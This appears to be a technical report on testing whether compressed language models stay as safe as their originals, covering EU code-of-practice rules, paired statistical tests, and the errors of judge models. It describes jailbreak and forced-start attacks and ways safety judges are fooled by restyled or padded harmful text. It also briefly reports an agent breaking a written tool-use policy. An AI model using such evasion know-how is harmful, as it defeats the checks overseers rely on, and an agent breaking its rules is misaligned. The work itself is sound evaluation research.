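The original models also differ widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. Before compression, the five models in the clinical study refused between 10.2 and 74.9 percent of the harmful medical requests, a gap larger than any change quantization caused. With a margin of five percentage points, a copy of the weakest model could pass while refusing only 5.2 percent, but a copy of the strongest would fail if it refused 69 percent.

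Small losses can also add up when people compress a model in stages. Suppose one developer quantizes the weights to 8 bits, another reduces them to 4 bits, and a server operator then quantizes the cache. Each shows that the new version's failure rate is at most 2 percentage points higher than the previous version's. The final version's failure rate could then be 6 points higher than the original's. If each step could instead double the rate, the final rate could be eight times the original.

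The rule that no prompt may get worse does not have this problem. If, on every prompt, the 8-bit copy is no worse than the original and the 4-bit copy is no worse than the 8-bit copy, then the 4-bit copy is no worse than the original. With a margin or factor, evaluators can avoid the problem by comparing every new copy with the model they originally tested, not with the previous copy.

"No worse" also applies only to the property named in the claim. Differential assertion checking can miss a change that makes a program hang, because a new version that never finishes cannot fail an assertion. Similarly, a language model that refuses every request would pass a relative test on harmful requests, so the claim also needs a condition on harmless ones.

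### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The EU's voluntary code for the most advanced AI models contains a relative rule. Developers who sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Act imposes extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

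Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, define "similarly safe or safer" separately for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The comparison starts from a safe reference model. In addition to the requirement that it has passed a full assessment or was on the market before the chapter appeared, the developer must know enough about the reference model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

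- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference, for example in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

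The developer also has to allow a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information, but the chapter gives no number.

A model that qualifies does not need an independent external evaluation for that risk, and the developer does not have to give outside evaluators free access to it after release. The developer also does not have to publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the developer no longer has to update the report every six months. The developer still has to send the report to the EU's AI Office and justify the comparison in it.

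These conditions would be a weak test of a compressed copy. The benchmark condition seems designed for dangerous capabilities, which compression usually leaves unchanged or reduces. A copy could score lower than the original on a biology test and still refuse fewer requests for help with a weapon. The safeguards condition covers lost refusals, but mainly if the developer already knows of them or has reason to suspect them.

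It is also unclear how often the rule would apply to compression. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) mention quantization as one technique that makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The Commission treats later work by or for the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle, so a developer's own 4-bit build is not a new model. For comparisons, however, Samwald and colleagues define "model" as a single version, so a developer could arguably compare its compressed version with the full-precision one.

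Even without such a comparison, the developer must describe the versions it releases and how their risks differ. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that compression has materially undermined its case for the model's safety, it must complete a new full assessment before releasing the compressed version.

Most third parties who compress a model have no such duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary quantization uses a tiny fraction of that, so the rule does not require the people who make most 4-bit builds for phones and laptops to compare them with any other model.

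## Testing a no-worse claim on paired prompts

To show that a compressed model is no worse than the original, a tester has to put an upper bound on the difference between their failure rates. Testers usually do this with a paired test, in which they give both models the same prompts, record whether each response passes or fails, and compare the results prompt by prompt.

### Why both models should answer the same prompts

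Let b be the number of new failures, where the original passes and the copy fails, and c the number of repaired failures, where the reverse happens. With n prompts,

difference = (b − c) / n

churn = (b + c) / n

To see how far the measured difference could be off by chance, score each prompt +1 for a new failure, −1 for a repaired one and 0 if the verdict stays the same. The difference is the average score. The squared score is 1 whenever the verdict changes, so its average is the churn, and the variance of the score is the churn minus the squared difference. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is therefore

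SE = √((churn − difference²) / n)

When the difference is small, its precision depends almost entirely on the churn and the number of prompts.

If the models answered separate sets of prompts, one set might happen to be harder, and the variance would be F(1 − F) + G(1 − G), where F and G are the two failure rates. On the 400 jailbreak prompts that Kaya gave to Llama-3.2-3B, the original complied with 45.0 percent and the 4-bit build with 34.8 percent. The verdict changed on 67 prompts, which gives the difference a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. With separate sets of 400 prompts, the standard error would have been 3.4 points, and matching the paired test's precision would have taken three times as many prompts for each model.

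A tester cannot work out the churn from the two rates alone. *The Illusion of Equivalency* includes a proof of this for accuracy, and the same reasoning applies to refusal. If each model refuses 90 percent of prompts, both may refuse the same 90 percent, or their refusals may overlap on only 80 percent. The churn could be anything from 0 to 20 percent, so the tester needs both models' verdicts on every prompt.

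Everything else about the two runs must also match. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Amogh Singh scored a single set of answers to school mathematics problems with two standard rules. Accuracy was 23.2 percent under one rule, which rejected answers such as "$18" because of the dollar sign, and 56.6 percent under the other. A refusal test could go wrong in the same way if the two models were tested with different reply limits or keyword lists.

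### Three claims and three tests

Testers often confuse three claims about the difference:

| Claim | What the data have to rule out | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The copy is worse | The two models fail equally often | One-sided McNemar test |
| The copy is no worse than the margin allows | The copy is worse by the margin or more | Non-inferiority test |
| The two rates are equivalent | The rates differ by the margin or more, in either direction | Two one-sided tests |

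The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the original version of the first test in 1947, and Kübler and colleagues adapted it to compressed models in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. It uses only the prompts on which the verdicts differ. If the models fail equally often, each changed verdict is as likely to be a new failure as a repaired one, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses:

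p = P(X ≥ b), where X ~ Binomial(b + c, ½)

Suppose 12 verdicts change and ten are new failures. The probability of ten or more heads in 12 tosses of a fair coin is (66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096, or 1.9 percent, so the tester has fairly good evidence that the copy is worse. With nine new failures, the probability would be 7.3 percent, above the usual limit of 5 percent.

With enough prompts, this test can detect very small changes. Kübler and colleagues compared Llama-3.3-70B with and without an 8-bit cache and attention calculation on 20,282 benchmark questions. Accuracy fell by 0.29 points and the churn was 4.2 percent, which gives a standard error of 0.14 points. Pooling all the questions gave a p-value of 0.025, and two other ways of combining the benchmarks gave 0.046 and 0.076. They report a degradation if any of the three values is below 0.05, so their false-alarm rate could be as high as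 15 percent. The drop is probably real, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

Failing to detect a difference is not evidence that the copy is safe. If "no significant difference" counted as a pass, every copy would pass a McNemar test on four prompts, because even four new failures give p = 0.0625, which is above the 5 percent level. On 100 prompts, six new failures and two repaired ones give p = 0.145, yet the copy could easily be 8 percentage points worse.

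For a no-worse claim, the tester has to declare a margin m before seeing the results and then check that

difference + 1.645 × SE < m

The left side is a 95 percent upper confidence limit. A copy that is worse by exactly the margin passes about 5 percent of the time, and one that is worse by more passes less often. A smaller test is harder to pass because its standard error is larger.

An equivalence claim also requires the difference minus 1.645 × SE to be above −m. Both conditions hold when the 90 percent interval around the measured difference lies between −m and m. The interval is 90 percent because each condition is tested at the 5 percent level.

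Kaya's comparisons of 4-bit builds show how the answers can differ. This table uses Kaya's margin of 5 points:

| Comparison | Change in harmful replies, with 90% interval | Evidence that the copy is worse | At most 5 points worse | Equivalent within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | +6.2 (+3.3 to +9.1) | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Llama-3.2-3B, forced start | 0.0 (−3.0 to +3.0) | No | Shown | Shown |
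| Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks | −10.3 (−13.5 to −7.0) | No | Shown | Not shown |
| Qwen3-4B, forced start, human labels | −4.0 (−10.8 to +0.3) | No | Shown | Not shown |
| Llama-3.2-3B, forced start, human labels | +0.7 (−9.1 to +10.7) | No | Not shown | Not shown |

Four of the five comparisons give no evidence of harm, but in the last row that is only because the interval is wide. The copy in that row could be almost 11 points worse. Kaya planned only the equivalence test, so the "at most 5 points worse" column illustrates the method and is not a result Kaya claimed.

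A statistically significant difference can also be acceptable. In the 70-billion-weight model, the 0.29-point drop in accuracy has an upper limit of about 0.53 points, so the data show both that accuracy fell and that the drop was under 1 point.

For harmful requests, a developer usually needs only the no-worse claim, not equivalence, because it is acceptable for the compressed copy to comply less often. The Llama build in the third row passes for that reason. Refusals of harmless prompts need a second no-worse test with its own margin.

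### How many prompts the test needs

The number of prompts depends on how often a good copy should pass. Suppose the copy's failure rate is exactly equal to the original's, and the developer wants it to pass the no-worse test 80 percent of the time. To pass, the measured difference has to be below m − 1.645 × SE. When the true difference is zero, the measured one is below 0.842 × SE in 80 percent of tests. Setting the two equal gives

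m = (1.645 + 0.842) × SE

With a true difference of zero, SE is √(churn / n), so

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × churn / m² ≈ 6.18 × churn / m²

With 10 percent churn and a 2-point margin, n is 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.02², or about 1,550 prompts. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number to about 6,200.

Singh gives the same formula but presents it as the number needed for two one-sided tests to have 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of passing an equivalent copy. That is a mistake. An equivalence test also fails when the copy looks too much better than the original. If each side has a 20 percent chance of failing, the copy passes only 60 percent of the time. For an 80 percent chance overall, each side can fail only 10 percent of the time, which replaces 0.842 with 1.282:

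n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × churn / m² ≈ 8.56 × churn / m²

An equivalence test therefore needs about 39 percent more prompts than Singh's tables list. For MMLU, with a median churn of 14 percent and a 2-point margin, the number rises from 2,164 to about 3,000. The appendix explains why 1.645 is right for the 5 percent risk but does not discuss the value for power. Planners who follow the tables will reject 40 percent of perfectly equivalent copies instead of 20 percent. The mistake does not make the test less safe, because a copy outside the margin is no more likely to pass.

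This table shows the approximate number of prompts for both kinds of claim, with the no-worse claim first:

| Churn | 5-point margin | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 70 / 100 | 460 / 640 | 1,850 / 2,570 |
| 10% | 250 / 340 | 1,550 / 2,140 | 6,180 / 8,560 |
| 18% | 450 / 620 | 2,780 / 3,850 | 11,130 / 15,410 |

The churn has to be estimated from a pilot test or from similar models. It reached 18.5 percent in Kaya's 4-bit builds, so a cautious planner would use the last row for a 4-bit build.

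These numbers assume that the copy is exactly as good as the original. If the copy is really 1 point worse and the margin is 2 points, only 1 point of room remains, and the no-worse test at 10 percent churn needs about 6,200 prompts instead of 1,550. If the copy is 1 point better, about 690 prompts are enough.

Prompts whose verdicts never change add nothing to the McNemar test, so Kübler and colleagues suggest removing them. They ran the original Llama-3.1-8B ten times on 12,032 questions with a little random sampling, then dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong, which were almost half the set. But a 4-bit version changed 2,472 verdicts on the full set, including 356 on the dropped questions.

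For a safety test, this filter would remove the requests that the original model always refuses, which probably include the most dangerous ones. New failures on those requests matter most. Dropping prompts also raises the difference and the churn, so a 2-point margin on the full set would become a 4-point margin on half of it.

### What published comparisons show

Singh collected public question-by-question results for 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The models had between 1.3 and 405 billion weights. The median churn was 12.0 percent and the median net change was 2.2 points, so churn was about five times as large. In 145 comparisons the two models had equal accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme of these, on 198 geography questions, 34 answers became wrong and 34 became right.

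The comparisons come from two groups:

| | Community builds of 2023-era models | One vendor's builds of Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median churn | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median net change | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Significant difference | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

The newer builds changed far fewer answers, but most comparisons in both groups had too few questions for a conclusive result. The percentages add to slightly more than 100 because 11 comparisons showed a significant difference that was also provably smaller than 2 points.

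Singh also audited claims in research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation that a compressed model matches its original. Sixteen claims met the audit's criteria. None had a margin set in advance, and ten were worded only in terms such as "negligible". None of the sources released question-by-question results for the tasks in its claim, though three did for other tasks, so no outsider could run a paired test of the claims.

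Five claims could not be assessed. Of the other 11, ten were based on evaluations with enough questions for a 2-point margin, even at the high end of plausible churn. The exception was the paper that introduced GPTQ, which used 1,838 questions where Singh's formula required 2,010. The other ten evaluations would still be large enough at typical churn if the formula were corrected, because they could detect differences of half the margin or less. Singh does not call any of the claims false, but readers cannot check them.

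### From benchmark accuracy to safety

Singh's data cover right and wrong answers on benchmarks, not refusals. The formulas still apply to safety, because they require only a pass-or-fail verdict for each prompt. A larger sample does not remove errors made by the judge that gives the verdicts.

The churn figures from benchmarks do not apply to safety prompts, so a tester has to measure churn on those prompts directly. The balance between new and repaired failures may also differ. Models usually get many benchmark questions wrong, so many answers can change in either direction. If the original model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests, the compressed copy can repair failures on at most 1 percent. With 10 percent churn, at least 9 percent would have to be new failures, a net loss of at least 8 points. High churn is much more worrying in a model that almost always refuses than in one that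 refuses half the time.

Safety test sets are also smaller. MMLU has 14,042 questions, while XSTest has 250 safe prompts and the set of harmful requests that Xu and colleagues used has 520. At 10 percent churn, for a copy identical in quality to the original to have an 80 percent chance of passing a no-worse test, the margin must be at least 5.0 points with 250 prompts, or 3.4 points with 520. A developer who wants to claim "at most 1 point worse" needs thousands of new prompts.

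Singh also made 4-bit builds of four models with GPTQ and AWQ, guiding the rounding with five different random samples from the same text collection, and tested them on two benchmarks. In five of the eight model-benchmark combinations, the better method depended on the sample. On MMLU, the GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.7 points below the AWQ build with one sample and 1.8 points above it with another. If refusals are as sensitive to the sample as accuracy is, a developer who repeats the same recipe with new sample text has a new copy to test, because the earlier copy's certificate does not cover it.

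### Rare harms

The standard error formula fails when very few verdicts change. If a tester runs 50 prompts and no verdict changes, the churn is zero, which makes the standard error zero, and the copy appears to pass with any margin. But the exact calculation for a sample without failures shows that the copy could still newly fail on up to 5.8 percent of prompts.

A safer method for rare harms is to put an upper limit on the rate of new failures only. The compressed model's failure rate can't exceed the original's by more than that, because repaired failures only reduce the difference. As in a test of one model, a limit of 0.1 percentage points takes 2,995 prompts with no new failures. Ignoring repaired failures makes this method cautious, but only slightly when the original hardly ever fails, because there is little to repair.

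Showing that the copy fails at most twice as often as the original takes more data. Suppose each model fails on one prompt in 1,000, and never on the same prompt as the other. Half of all failures then come from the copy. If the copy failed twice as often as the original, its share would be two thirds. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that the share is below two thirds, a tester needs about 55 failures in total, which takes about 27,500 prompts, each answered by both models.

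Showing that the same copy fails less than 0.2 percent of the time takes about 10,000 responses, all from the copy. Comparing it with the original takes more responses because the tester also has to estimate the original's failure rate. For a failure as rare and serious as giving working nerve-agent instructions, testing against a fixed limit can therefore require fewer responses than a comparison.

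Harder prompts, such as jailbreaks, produce more failures for the same number of responses, but the result then applies only to prompts of that kind.

### Several properties at once

A certificate often covers several properties, such as refusal of weapons requests, privacy and honesty. If the developer issues it only when the copy passes a separate no-worse test for every property, each test can keep its 5 percent risk of a false pass. A copy that is unacceptably worse on privacy would have to pass the privacy test by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent however many other tests there are. The stricter limit of 0.25 percent for each of 20 tests is necessary only if the developer reports each pass as a separate claim and wants at most a 5 percent chance that any of them is false.

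Requiring a copy to pass every test makes good copies fail more often. If a good copy has an 80 percent chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33 percent chance of passing all five. Raising the chance of passing all five to 80 percent takes about 1.8 times as many prompts per property, or about 2,800 instead of 1,550 in the example with 10 percent churn and a 2-point margin.

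Tests for evidence of harm need the opposite treatment, because each additional test is another chance of a false alarm. Kaya uses Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. When Qwen2.5-3B's replies started with "Sure, here is", the 4-bit build was 4.3 points more harmful, with p = 0.047 before correction for three tests and 0.14 after. The correction is reasonable when looking for real effects, but it is dangerous if "nothing significant" counts as a pass, because a developer could then make the test easier to pass by adding more properties.

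Pooling all the prompts into one test can hide opposite changes. In Kaya's forced-start test, the three 4-bit builds together had 138 new failures and 112 repaired ones, not a significant difference (p = 0.11). But Qwen2.5-3B alone had 68 new failures and 33 repaired ones. Likewise, the average rate of refusing safe requests barely changed in Abbas and colleagues' study, but the rate changed significantly in four models, rising in two and falling in two.

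Kübler and colleagues therefore add a test that takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a drop and compares that drop with the largest one chance alone would produce across all the benchmarks. For a build of Llama-3.1-8B with 8-bit weights, the pooled test did not detect a drop (p = 0.21), but this test gave p = 0.014. A safety tester could apply the same method to categories of harm, since a compressed model might stop refusing requests in only one of them.

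### Sampling temperature

Temperature controls how random a model's sampling is, and a temperature of 0 is the same as greedy decoding.

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine chat models at three levels of precision and six temperatures from 0 to 1. Six judge models labeled the resulting responses, about 322,000 in all. In seven of the nine models, the 4-bit builds were no easier to attack than the originals. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent.

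Temperature had a larger effect on how consistently the models decided. At a temperature of 1, the measure of unstable decisions reached 53 percent in the worst case, even where the average success rate of attacks changed only modestly. Quantization and temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects, and their combined effect was mostly smaller than the sum of their separate effects. This is reassuring about averages across these models, but a particular copy still needs to be tested at the temperature people will use.

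Instability also affects uncompressed models. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four of them 876 harmful prompts, with five runs at each of four temperatures. At temperature 0, between 5 and 12 percent of prompts got at least one verdict that differed from the others, possibly because of rounding differences on the graphics chips. At temperature 1, the figure was 13 to 24 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, 89 percent of copyright requests had unstable verdicts, but none of the 15 self-harm requests did.

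Random sampling makes a paired test less precise, because the copy and the original can get different results on a prompt even when they have the same probability of failing it. Extra responses are most useful on new prompts, but sampling the same prompts repeatedly helps if the tester has run out of new ones. Larsen recommends at least three responses to each prompt.

Suppose a tester has 400 prompts and sampling alone produces 19 percent churn, about what Kaya found between two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B. With one response per prompt from each model, the standard error is 2.2 points, and an equally safe copy has an 80 percent chance of passing only if the margin is at least 5.4 points. With five responses per prompt, the standard error falls to 1.0 point and the required margin to 2.4 points. The tester should average each model's five verdicts on a prompt before comparing the models.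 If compression has raised the failure probability on some prompts and lowered it on others, repeated sampling reduces the standard error by less.

Greedy decoding can be enough to find large failures. Xu and colleagues repeated their tests of four models with quantized caches at a temperature of 0.6, using three random seeds for each model. The share of lost refusals stayed within 5 points of the greedy result in all 12 runs, and the models that had collapsed under greedy decoding collapsed again. But results within 5 points of each other could still differ by more than 2 points, so a no-worse claim with a 2-point margin needs its own test at the temperature users will get.

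## Learned judges that decide whether two differently worded answers are equally safe

Comparing the text of two answers is a poor way to tell whether they are equally safe. A refusal can be completely reworded and still be a refusal, but changing one word turns "I can't explain how to make a nerve agent" into "I can explain how to make a nerve agent."

Scores that compare meaning, such as BERTScore, can match synonyms, but they average over the whole text, so one dangerous sentence in a long and otherwise identical refusal hardly changes the score. Keyword searches are no better, and missed many of the refusals in Abbas and colleagues' sample.

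Testers usually rely on a language model or trained classifier as a judge, which reads each response and decides whether it is harmful. Kaya, Kadadekar and Ferrara all measured safety this way. BEAVER's limits on toxic text are guaranteed, but they apply to how often a classifier rejects the responses, not how often a person would.

### Judging one answer or comparing two

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between pointwise and pairwise judges. A pointwise judge reads one response at a time and classifies it, for example as harmful or harmless. Two responses count as equally safe if they are in the same class. This relation is transitive, so if A is as safe as B and B is as safe as C, then A is as safe as C.

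A pairwise judge reads two responses together and could decide directly whether they are equally safe. Its answers need not be transitive. Suppose it accepts any two responses whose severity differs by less than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Response | Severity |
|---|---|
| A refuses | 0.0 |
| B names the type of chemical involved | 0.4 |
| C lists the ingredients | 0.8 |

A judge may rate answers A and B equally safe, and B and C equally safe, but not A and C. Small losses could therefore add up over several rounds of compression, as they can with a margin. A pairwise judge also gives no failure rate for either model, so it can't support an absolute guarantee. Its answer may depend on which response comes first, one of several known biases of language-model judges that Kadadekar lists.

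Sorting answers into classes has a drawback too, because it hides any change within a class. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how well judges recognize successful attacks, uses a scale from 1 for an explicit refusal to 5 for full compliance, and counts 3 and above as harmful. If a compressed copy's answers moved from 3 to 5, the harm rate would not change, but a slight move from 2 to 3 would count as a new failure. A tester using such a scale can set a separate limit on answers that score 5.

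### How often judges are wrong

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a fixed set of responses. Its accuracy on that set may not carry over to responses in a different style. Eiras and colleagues took 100 responses with human labels, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports and stories. New human labels agreed with the old ones for at least 99 percent of the rewritten responses. This table shows the percentage of harmful responses that each of four judges missed:

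| Judge | Original wording | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 14 | 24 | 36 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 48 | 52 | 70 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

The largest increase, 24 points for the HarmBench classifier, comes from 12 of 50 responses, so its exact size is uncertain. Deliberate attempts to fool the judges had larger effects. When Eiras and colleagues placed harmless text before and after each response, WildGuard, initially the most accurate judge, missed all 50 harmful ones.

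*A Coin Flip for Safety* tests judges on harder material: responses from four chat models to five kinds of attack, from plain harmful requests to automated searches for jailbreaks. Human labelers reviewed 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful and agreed on only 1,437, or 22 percent. Four other judges assessed a balanced set of 2,746 of these responses and did little better than guessing. Their accuracy also depended on which model had written the response. On replies to plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45 percent of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58 percent for a 27-billion-weight Gemma model.

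Judges probably do better on ordinary test data than on this labeled set. The set contains only responses that another judge had flagged, so it leaves out most of the plain, easily recognized refusals. The labelers also rated a model's willingness to comply, whether or not its instructions would work. A judge that looks for usable instructions would disagree with some of these labels without being wrong.

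Writing a precise definition of harm into the judge's instructions may not help much. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges two altered definitions of safety. One allowed any mention of self-harm but banned any mention of sexual content, and the other banned even neutral information about sensitive topics. On a multilingual set of user requests, more than 15 percent of the verdicts should have changed, but only about 5 percent did. Removing the definition barely changed the judges' accuracy.

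These figures understate how well the judges could follow the new definitions. When Alloula and colleagues replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and did not mention safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most of these tests concerned requests, but results for responses were similar. So if a tester's specification accepts any response that contains no ingredient, quantity or step, the tester can't assume that the judge applies this rule rather than the one it learned in training.

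Kaya's judge and Kaya's own labels also disagreed partly because they used different definitions of harm. In the forced start, where each reply began with a few supplied words of compliance, the judge marked 21.1 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's replies as harmful, compared with 38.3 percent in the human labels. Kaya stopped every reply after 128 tokens, and 85 percent of the 4-bit build's replies reached that limit. Many opened like a refusal and were cut off at about the point where they began to comply. The judge tended to require harmful content in the text itself, whereas Kaya counted any reply that had clearly begun to deliver it. The two disagreed on 27.9 percent of the truncated replies and 12.9 percent of the complete ones. When the judge flagged one of this model's replies, the human label agreed 86 to 92 percent of the time, so most of the judge's errors were missed harms.

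### Correcting a fixed limit for judge errors

A tester who knows how often a judge errs can still certify a fixed limit on the failure rate. Let r be the copy's true failure rate. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. On average, the judge flags this share of all responses:

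judged rate = TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × r

If TPR is larger than FPR, the judged rate rises with r. The true rate is then below a limit exactly when the judged rate is below

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × limit

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, base a statistical test on this corrected threshold. With a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.02 and a limit of 1 percent, it is

0.02 + 0.88 × 0.01 = 0.0288, or 2.88 percent

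A tester who ignored the judge's errors and required a judged rate below 1 percent would reject nearly every copy, because even a copy that never fails has an expected judged rate of 2 percent. With a different judge, ignoring the errors could let a bad copy pass. If a judge detects only half of all harms and raises no false alarms, the judged rate must be below 0.5 percent for the true rate to be below 1 percent. A copy with a judged rate of 0.9 percent would pass an uncorrected test even though it fails 1.8 percent of the time.

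The tester has to estimate TPR and FPR from a calibration set, a sample of responses with both human labels and judge verdicts. These estimates have errors of their own, so Feng and colleagues lower the threshold further. For a 5 percent risk of passing a bad copy, they subtract

1.645 × √( t(1 − t)/N + L² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − L)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ )

L is the limit, t is the corrected threshold and N is the number of responses the judge assessed. The calibration set contains n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless responses. The terms under the root allow for chance errors in the judged rate, the TPR and the FPR, in that order.

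When the limit is low, almost all responses are harmless and the FPR matters most. The following table uses the same judge and the same 1 percent limit, with 10,000 judged responses and 100 harmful responses in the calibration set:

| Harmless responses in the calibration set | Allowance | Judged rate has to be below |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.35 points | 1.53% |
| 1,000 | 0.77 points | 2.11% |
| 10,000 | 0.36 points | 2.52% |

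With 300 harmless responses, the test would usually reject even a copy that never fails, because the judge would mark about 2 percent of its responses as failures. In this case the tester would do better without the judge. If people labeled 300 responses from that copy and found no failures, the tester could conclude from those labels alone that the copy's failure rate is no more than about 1 percent.

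Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge is worth using. For large samples, their test is more likely to pass a good copy than one using the human labels alone if

(TPR − FPR)² > ( L² × TPR(1 − TPR)/r + (1 − L)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − r) ) / ( r(1 − r) )

Suppose the copy's failure rate is half the limit. At a limit of 10 percent, the judge in the example just meets this condition, with 0.77 on the left and 0.73 on the right. At a limit of 1 percent, the right side is 4.2, and the judge would help only if its FPR were below about 0.2 percent instead of 2 percent.

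The 5 percent risk is also approximate. Feng and colleagues call their control of it a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. They warn that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare, and that disagreement among human labelers is another problem for safety. The tester also has to choose the judge using data outside the calibration set, because picking the judge that looks best on that set would make its error rates seem too low.

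For rare harms, people can check every response that the judge flags. Suppose the judge screens 3,000 responses and flags about 60, and people find that none of these is harmful. Then, with 95 percent confidence, harmful responses that the judge can catch make up less than 0.1 percent of all responses. If the judge catches at least 90 percent of harmful responses, the total harmful rate is below 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11 percent. People have to read about 60 responses instead of 3,000, and false alarms no longer affect the result. The limit still depends on the catch rate, and would be 0.17 percent if the judge caught only 60 percent of harmful responses.

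If faults are rare enough, most flagged responses will be false alarms. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) estimates that if 1 percent of cases contained a fault, only 25 percent of the best judge's warnings would be correct. If 5 percent did, 63 percent of the warnings would be correct.

### When a judge makes different errors on the two models

In a relative guarantee, judge errors that affect both models equally partly cancel. If TPR and FPR are the same for both models, the judged difference equals the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. If that factor is 0.88, a true rise of 4 points appears as a rise of 3.5. The direction is right, but the tester also has to multiply the margin by 0.88, or the test will be too lenient.

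The errors no longer cancel if the judge recognizes fewer of the copy's harms than of the original's. This is an example of differential judge error, which means that the error rates depend on which model wrote the response:

| | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 10% | 14% |
| Harms that the judge catches | 90% | 60% |
| False alarms on harmless responses | 2% | 2% |
| Judged harm rate | 0.90 × 10 + 0.02 × 90 = 10.8% | 0.60 × 14 + 0.02 × 86 = 10.1% |

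The copy is 4 points more harmful, but the judged rate falls by 0.7 points. Testing more prompts would not help, because it would reduce only the chance error and make the tester more confident in the wrong answer.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, splits the judged difference into two parts. With the subscript O for the original, C for the copy and r for the true harm rates,

judged difference = (TPR_O − FPR_O) × (r_C − r_O) + δ

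δ = (TPR_C − TPR_O) × r_C + (FPR_C − FPR_O) × (1 − r_C)

The first part is the true difference after the usual shrinkage, here 0.88 × 4 = 3.5 points. The second, δ, is the effect of differential error, here −0.30 × 14 = −4.2 points. The judged difference is their sum, −0.7 points. It has the wrong sign whenever δ is opposite in sign to the shrunken true difference and larger in magnitude. In this example, that happens if the judge detects less than about 65 percent of the copy's harms. When two models are closer in safety, a smaller differential error can reverse the comparison.

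Hiding the models' names from the judge does not prevent differential error. A judge can apply the same rule to every response and still miss more harmful responses from the copy than from the original because the copy writes differently. In Eiras and colleagues' test, the HarmBench classifier caught 88 percent of harmful responses in their original wording and 64 percent after they were changed to a storytelling style, a gap nearly as large as the one in the example.

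The tester might try to repair the comparison by measuring the judge's error rates on the original model's responses and using them to correct the copy's judged rate. Solving the earlier formula for r gives

(10.12 − 2) / 0.88 = 9.2 percent

The copy's true rate is 14 percent. The same correction recovers the original's true rate of exactly 10 percent, so the copy still appears 0.8 points safer. Li proves that this method leaves an error of δ / (TPR_O − FPR_O), here −4.2 / 0.88 = −4.8 points. Without correction, the comparison was off by 4.7 points. Reusing the calibration removes the shrinkage but enlarges the differential error.

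Li measured these effects in AI agents, where a judge's verdicts can be checked against other evidence. For coding agents, that evidence was software tests. Three judges read fixes that 35 agents proposed for 250 software problems. GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2 and 69 percent of the failed fixes, depending on the agent, and all three judges tended to accept more of the stronger agents' failures. In 32 of 60 comparisons between versions, Li found differential error that chance was unlikely to explain. The judges reported eight improvements that the software tests could not establish, but they never confidently preferred a version that the tests had shown to be worse.

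One judge, GPT-6 Sol, did make that mistake with customer-service agents. GPT-4o's completion rate on retail tasks was 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, based on the final state of the store's database, but the judge rated it 17.8 points higher. Claude often used a tool and wrote to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy forbade but the database check did not cover. The judge was therefore measuring a different property from the reference, and this caused differential error because the two agents behaved differently.

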